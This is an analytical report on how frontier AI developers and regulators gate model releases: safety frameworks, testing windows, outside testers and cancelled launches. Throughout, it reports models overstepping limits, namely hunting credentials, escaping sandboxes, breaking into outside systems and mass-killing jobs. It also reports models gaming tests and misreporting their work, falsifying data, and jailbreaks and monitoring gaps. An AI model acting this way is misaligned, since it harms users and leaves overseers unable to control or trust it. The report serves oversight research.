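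| OpenAI | No gate in its framework | Security controls for dangerous models, and safeguards or a halt for the most dangerous | Review of the model and its safeguards | Review of the model and its safeguards, then a go/no-go decision |
| Google DeepMind | No gate | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety case for large-scale use of some models that could speed up AI research | Safety case if the model reaches a critical capability level |
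| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the European Commission, but no permission | Lighter tests at chosen points, and a judgement that the risk is acceptable | Partly covered | Full risk assessment and a report to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Regular summaries of the risk from internal use, sent to the state | Public report by the day of release |
| US voluntary framework | None | None | None | Optional government access up to 30 days ahead |

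None of these rules would have required the invented company described earlier to take a safety decision before 3 March, when its sales staff promised the model to a large customer. The company might have had to tell the European Commission that a large model was coming, but it would not have needed the Commission's permission. The earliest required decision would have come during training, and only if tests had shown the model to be dangerous.

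Some developers have no fixed trigger for a safety decision. All 12 company policies that METR compared in 2025 describe protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must act. A company without thresholds can still hold a model back, but no test result requires it to consider doing so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same approach, in which companies set thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if the matching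 protections are missing.

A promise like this puts the decision well before release, but it depends on early warning. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for tests showing that a model would stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold scale-up in training. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this safety margin, and that it could not yet predict so far ahead with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing.

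By May 2025 the policy also offered a middle course between full safeguards and a pause. If a model needed the third level of protection, ASL-3, and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That month Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but the company made it just before it activated ASL-3 for the first time and had to meet the standard.

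Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic explained that it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

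The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Finally, the company thought it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

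Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would go against the policy's purpose, and instead chose to rewrite the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected a pause to hurt more. But if rivals kept going, a pause by one company might hurt it badly and reduce the danger very little.

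Anthropic's own account suggests that the old policy worked while compliance was manageable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the policy with pushing it to do so. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy without penalty, so the policy was unlikely to hold once the company decided that compliance was too burdensome.

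The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's range of models and explains how dangerous they are, how they could cause harm and what protects against it. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances, although Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this.

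These reports come out on a schedule, so a model can go on sale between two of them. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a system card, Anthropic must discuss how a new model changes the previous Risk Report if the model is significantly more capable than the last one. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The revisions changed the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new chemical or biological weapons.

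Anthropic's management normally decides whether to release a model, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have a say when the decision rests partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers do not let the Trust veto an ordinary launch, but it could replace a majority of the board if it strongly disagreed with management.

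### OpenAI's decisions during training and before staff use

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, already provided for limits on development as well as deployment, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The April 2025 version has two danger levels. A model at the High level could make existing threats significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

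For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for most dangers, safeguards before release. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

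OpenAI writes that specification, so it can end the halt by finishing the document. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI judges whether they do. It may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

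Astra was the first test of the Critical rule. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reported that most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. The company did strengthen its safeguards and hold back some training.

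OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Its Preparedness Framework is about larger disasters, with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to models it has released. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

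In November 2026, OpenAI described a process that focuses much more on the period before release. OpenAI considers alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) too uncertain to prevent harm by itself during research, so it relies on isolation and monitoring at that stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Research models have not yet had all the safety training and reviews that released models get, and researchers sometimes run them at a larger scale than customers do. In one case, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem.

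Before employees can use a model outside this isolated environment, OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved, and adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. If the evidence falls short at any stage, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company is also developing a framework to formalize its guidelines for safety documentation during training.

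The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage. The company's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms, so a member who often objects to launches could lose the seat. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, sits above the company's leadership. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, with authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major model releases.

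The committee can ask for reports and review decisions, but the Preparedness Framework does not make board approval a condition of release. If the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. An independent committee that had to approve every launch would have more power, because management would need to convince it before each one.

### Google DeepMind and the Deep Think dispute

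Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before external launch. That version also extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust, so the power to overrule the governance body lies within Google and its parent company.

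In February 2026 a dispute arose over whether Gemini 3 Deep Think needed a new safety evaluation. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini 3 uses more computing power to reason before answering. If it counts as the same model reasoning for longer, the earlier safety tests may cover it. But longer reasoning can let a model solve problems it would otherwise fail, so the product could become more useful to a criminal even if Google had not retrained the model.

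OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests a sensible way to settle such cases. OpenAI tests its models on their most capable settings and requires a new assessment if a significant new feature means an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. By that standard, Deep Think would need new tests unless the original tests allowed Gemini 3 a similar amount of reasoning. Rerunning the tests would cost far less than training a new model.

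The dispute affects the timing of gates because a company that decides what counts as a new model also decides when it needs a review. For the same reason, the California court in *Save Tara* refused to let a city choose what counted as its own approval. As models gain more from extra reasoning and better tools, developers will be able to release much more capable products without training a new model, and a gate that applies only to new models will not cover them.

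### What the law requires before release

The European Union comes closest to requiring a decision. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. A company that signs must assess the most serious risks before it puts a model on the European market. It may market the model or continue developing it only if it judges those risks acceptable.

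European law requires the company to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, using criteria the company chooses within the Code's guidelines. The company must send a report to the AI Office, the European regulator, by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for approval. The AI Office can investigate and fine the company later.

Some duties begin only after release. OpenAI, for example, considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

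California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews catastrophic risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments for each new model, no later than the day it releases the model.

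SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and must report serious safety incidents. Officials may receive these reports well before a model goes on sale, but the reports do not give them the power to stop a launch.

The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing in seven minutes. A fine that small would hardly affect the decision at a release gate, although a company could lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

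The US federal government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a licensing requirement. But an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework has become one in practice, partly because officials used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If that is right, a developer may feel unable to refuse a government request to delay a release.

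Only the European rules require a company to decide before release that the risk is acceptable. California requires the company to explain its decision, and the federal framework gives officials a chance to look at the model before release. None of the three sets a minimum time between the end of testing and the launch.

### Danger before the release gate

Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment. During the review, it kept the model away from internal tools that would let it act on its own, such as the programming assistant Claude Code. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, reports that Anthropic introduced this waiting period for Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the system card 42 days after staff began using the model, when it offered the model to a restricted group of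 organisations.

Anthropic evidently thought nothing in the review was serious enough to keep the model from its staff. But the wiki also describes worrying behaviour by the model. It searched computer systems for passwords and other credentials, and tried to escape the restrictions on what it could do. It posted internal technical material on a public web page, which the user had not wanted. When asked to end one evaluation, it shut down all the evaluation jobs on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

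At least two of these incidents happened while the model was carrying out a user's request. A one-day review held before most employees have given the model any work could easily miss such problems. Mistakes like these may appear only in long tasks on real systems, where the model has a reason to take a shortcut and the access to do damage.

In its April report on Mythos Preview's risks, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released but could still sometimes take concerning actions. A model that behaves better than its predecessors can still do more harm when it misbehaves, because it is more capable and employees trust it with more important work.

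Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the review before internal deployment and describes the limits of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Models might hide their actions better than Anthropic believes, or recognise tests more often than it expects. Dangerous tendencies could also appear suddenly as models grow, or only in situations that are hard to find. These limits concern a much longer assessment of later models, but they apply more strongly to a 24-hour review, which has less time to try unusual situations.

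It can also be hard to tell which rules applied at a gate. Anthropic staff began to use Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, and it was the first model Anthropic evaluated under that version. A 24-hour review that finished by then would have started under the older version, which still contained the promise to pause. An outsider judging the review by the rules in force when it began would therefore need to use the older version. The shared date doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy for this model.

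Some models never reach a release gate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plans to release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that employees were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. That month Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic could catch a problem with a model like this only through the review before staff use and the regular Risk Reports.

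Even a review before staff use can be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into outside systems before any release review. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to attack the company whose systems they entered. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

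A safety test can itself be dangerous, because testers need to give the model enough freedom to show what it can do. A gate that depends on the results can't protect anyone from the test, so the developer has to choose isolation and monitoring measures and put them in place before the test begins, when it knows least about the model.

OpenAI has since required monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models and built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, before OpenAI described that system publicly, one of its agents got around a network restriction during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. A faster switch would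 shorten only the part of that delay that comes after people decide to use it.

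## How long do testers get, and can their findings still change a release?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and most methods of testing. Outside testers seldom get that long, but some have still found serious weaknesses within hours or days. OpenAI has fixed safeguards before a launch because of their findings.

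### Testing windows in 2025 and 2026

Some companies report testing windows by the date a tester first got access, and others by the number of days the tester worked. miclchen gathered the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot-checking the results. The table uses this collection for models up to GPT-5.5. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

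SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, and CAISI is the US government's testing centre. The working-day counts are approximate and not adjusted for public holidays.

| Model and release | Tester | Published window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
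| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, three weeks of work | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
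| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | 3 at most |
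| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

The median of these 13 testing windows is five working days, a quarter of the Code's figure. The invented company gave its testers two weeks before the chief executive signed, longer than nine of the 13 windows.

GPT-5 is the only model that may have met the 20-day standard. METR received access four weeks before the release, or exactly 20 working days. But its evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether access lasted until launch day.

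The Code's figure is a guide and covers model evaluations in general, so a company might satisfy it with a long internal evaluation while giving outsiders three days. Another 2025 standard, AEF-1, also mentions 20 business days, but only as the time often needed for "substantially novel systems". Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so testers could probably reuse much of their earlier work. That excuse for short testing is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated as Critical in cybersecurity.

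A company can test a model at length even when outsiders get only a short window. OpenAI disclosed in August that Astra might be Critical, weeks before the launch. It also replayed 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff to compare Astra's behaviour with that of an earlier model. Anthropic's employees had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before outside organisations could use it. The table therefore shows how much opportunity outsiders had to check a company's work, but very little about how much work the company did.

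The testing windows are also weak evidence of when a company decided to release a model. Testers may get a model a week before launch because executives have fixed the date and regard the test as a formality, or because engineers have only just finished the model.

The published figures may not be typical either. Many companies name their outside testers without giving dates, and those that allow the least time have the least reason to disclose how long testers had. For Google DeepMind, miclchen found only a statement that outside groups had tested an early-2024 Gemini model for "a number of weeks".

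### Has testing become shorter?

Complaints about rushed testing predate these models. In July 2024 The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o, which came out that May, before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The Post also reported that staff had squeezed the final safety tests into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

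OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o gives a longer timetable. Outside experts tried to make successive versions of the model misbehave from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. The two accounts are compatible, because the experts could have started early while the company's own tests for catastrophic dangers, which had to wait for a nearly finished model, all fell in the last week before the launch.

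The party proves little, because a company can cancel a party more easily than almost anything else connected with a launch. The compressed tests are more worrying, because if staff had found a serious problem on the last day, they would have had no time to fix it without delaying the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

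*Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page that quotes the newspaper's report, compares more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 in 2023 with less than a week for o3, and calculates a drop of over 95%. This comparison is unfair because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 but did not publish how long each of them had the model. Some testers may have had o3 for less than a week, but METR had it for at least 15 days. Still, a company that releases a new model every few months cannot spend seven months testing each one, so testing time has very likely fallen since GPT-4.

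Testing windows have not kept shrinking since then. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, at least 15 days with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo three days with one flagship model and SecureBio almost three weeks with the next. Testing time now seems to depend more on the tester and the launch than on any general trend.

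OpenAI's point about automation has also become stronger. One part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours. A thousand GPUs could do that in a little over eight days, and 10,000 could do it in less than one. For this kind of test, the number of days matters less than how much computing power the company is willing to use.

### What testers do with the time

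Other parts of an evaluation are much harder to speed up. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and published its report that June. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a second version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR then gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

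METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

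METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. Interpreting the results was evidently harder than running the tasks. Testers need time to read what the model did and work out what the score means, and here they also had to rely on the developer for some of the evidence.

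Tests also take longer as models become able to work longer on their own. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a web browser without human help, it took 29 hours to succeed for the first time. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official version. Those 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day window, even with the model running day and night.

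Apollo Research ran out of time to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on the Monday, ten days before the launch, though it has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than these dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's early tests found no glaring misbehaviour, but the model often said that it might be in a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so Apollo needed new experiments to learn much about its real tendencies. Apollo expected these to take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment.

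Apollo's decision did not mean it had found Opus 4.6 dangerous, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic did not need a favourable assessment from Apollo, so Apollo running out of time had the same practical effect as Apollo finding nothing wrong.

Seven months later, Apollo did report on GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in about half of the samples. Given this awareness and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

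A longer window would solve only part of this problem. With 20 days, Apollo could have built more convincing scenarios, but a more capable model might have recognized those as tests too. METR warned that future models might look better behaved because they had learned to avoid detection. In its view, an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

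### Which version do they test?

Testers often receive a checkpoint that differs from the model the company later sells. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo received a "near-final" version of Astra. But METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One reason is that training continues during the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company takes snapshots throughout training and makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Testers use helpful-only versions to measure what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards.

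Differences between the tested and released versions matter more for some findings than for others. If an early checkpoint can already plan a cyberattack, the finished model almost certainly can too. But results on how reliably the model refuses to help may be out of date after a few days of extra training or a change to a filter.

Companies therefore have to choose between giving testers more time and giving them a version closer to the one released. A tester who gets the model six weeks before launch may find problems that later training removes and miss problems that it introduces. A tester who gets the final version three days before launch is testing what customers will use, but can do little to change it.

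OpenAI avoided some of this difficulty with GPT-6.2 Astra by giving SecureBio access twice. SecureBio received the first versions on 26 October 2026 and updated launch candidates on 6 November. It delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release.

### Findings that changed a launch

SecureBio also found a weakness in GPT-6.2 that OpenAI repaired. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that could aid biological misuse, and uses separate classifiers to detect and block them. SecureBio switched off the classifiers and asked for help with evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. An early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test.

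SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. That left 18 days before the launch, which was enough time for the repair and for SecureBio to check that it worked.

This case is only a modest exception to the strong form of the claim about release gates. The versions with all their production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so SecureBio's finding strengthened a second line of defence. OpenAI might have noticed the problem without help, and there is no sign that the launch date moved.

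The outcome was less satisfactory with GPT-5.5 in April. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI still had time to change the safeguards, and said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version, so the finding came too late for AISI to check the fix.

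Six hours is also very short compared with the standard proposed in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code. It suggests that before releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities, a company should verify that thousands of hours of attempts cannot produce a universal jailbreak. The suggestion does not apply directly to GPT-5.5's jailbreak, which involved cybersecurity. A thousand hours of attempts also need not take long, since 25 people could do that much work in a week.

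OpenAI made similar repairs after searching for new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. It found several techniques that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and it added protections against them. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Other results on Astra remained unresolved at launch. AISI put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

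Astra sometimes identified the exercise as a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality. AISI was still running experiments to test this when OpenAI published its system card on release day. AISI had also been unable to finish testing how well monitors could catch the model misbehaving during longer tasks, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

OpenAI released Astra before an outside tester could explain one of its most worrying results. The company had reasons to go ahead. Its own tests suggested that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, and it added a system that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be acting without permission.

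There is no public report of a company retraining a whole model or postponing a launch because of these outside findings. That fits the weak form of the claim, but it does not show whether a gate could have stopped a release. The cases where companies cancelled or restricted a release are better evidence on that question.

### How independent are the testers?

Outside testers work under terms set by the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

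The agreement benefits both sides. If a developer could not keep its secrets, it would share much less, and METR would know less about the model. METR praised OpenAI for telling it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to hide its misbehaviour. An outsider could not have discovered these by sending questions to the model.

This kind of cooperation depends on individual employees, which is why a dispute at OpenAI attracted so much attention. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company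 did not name the organisation or describe the information.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

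OpenAI disputes this. It said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something the rules did not allow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes a disagreement about how staff may work with outside evaluators, which fits that reading. But Balesni's explanation of the company's motive and OpenAI's denial cannot both be right. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied.

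The dismissals could affect testing whatever the motive was. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may now tell an outside tester less, even when the information is harmless to share and could help find a problem.

No public evidence shows that the dispute changed the result of any test before a release. METR had already published its report on the break-in in late August. OpenAI also continued to use outside testers. It gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 less than four weeks after the first news of the dismissals, and acted on the weakness SecureBio found. However, SecureBio could find that weakness by sending requests to the model, whereas METR's investigation of the break-in depended much more on what OpenAI's staff were willing and allowed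 to tell it.

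## Have safety gates stopped or changed releases?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in the company's safety tests. This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer dropping a model for safety reasons shortly before launch. More often, developers have delayed a model, restricted who could use it, or launched it with added safeguards.

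The table lists the main cases, starting with the one where the company changed its plans most. It leaves out releases that governments stopped.

| Outcome | Model | Who decided | Evidence | Time before launch | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Worse results than its predecessor on deception and on staying within a task | Days or weeks | A wait of two and a half to seven weeks for GPT-6.2 |
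| Delayed | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | No bad result, but the company wanted more tests | About a week | About three weeks |
| Delayed, then restricted at first | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber abilities | No public launch date | Paused research and extra computing for monitoring |
| Restricted | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Strong cyber abilities | No public launch date | Lost sales to everyone outside the chosen group |
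| Safeguards added | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Tests that could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Ready on launch day | New filters and tighter security |
| Unchanged | Early GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Microsoft | None, because the review board had not seen it | The test began without a review | None known |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra next but scrapped the release over safety concerns, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal. According to Zeff, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so weak performance does not explain the decision.

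The model had also become less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a user who gets a false account of what an agent did may not know there is anything to undo.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision, but it is not clear who made it. The press reports also don't mention any capability threshold that GPT-6.1 had newly crossed. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so OpenAI may have applied a standard that its published framework did not specify.

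News outlets disagreed at first about whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or postponed it. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Gangwar (2026) called it a cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, but noted that OpenAI could still launch the model later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

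If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version of Astra. OpenAI has not published what this cost. If a new model brings in an extra $500 million a month, the invented figure used earlier, the wait would have cost about $280 million to $770 million.

### Did the gate work, or did the product line just go on?

There is a strong case that the gate worked, because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after a bad test result. The company's annual developer conference was the next day, and Gangwar thought it could have announced the model there. If the tests had been a formality, OpenAI would have had good reason to go ahead. The cancellation refutes the strong form of the claim, that safety gates never stop a release that has already been decided.

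Under the weak form of the claim, a gate changes only how and when a company releases a model. Taken literally, that is also false here, because OpenAI cancelled a model it had intended to sell. But OpenAI did not give up on selling a model that powerful. Zeff reported that the company would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

It matters how closely GPT-6.2 is related to the model OpenAI dropped. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, states that OpenAI planned to use GPT-6.1's base model for further research. If GPT-6.2 came from that base model, OpenAI in effect retrained a faulty model and sold it under the next version number.

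That could still be a good result, because both faults were in the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, and engineers can sometimes correct behaviour with more training. If GPT-6.2 did clearly better than GPT-6.1 on the same tests of deception and overstepping, the gate kept a faulty model from customers, but if it did about as badly, the gate only delayed the release of a model with similar faults.

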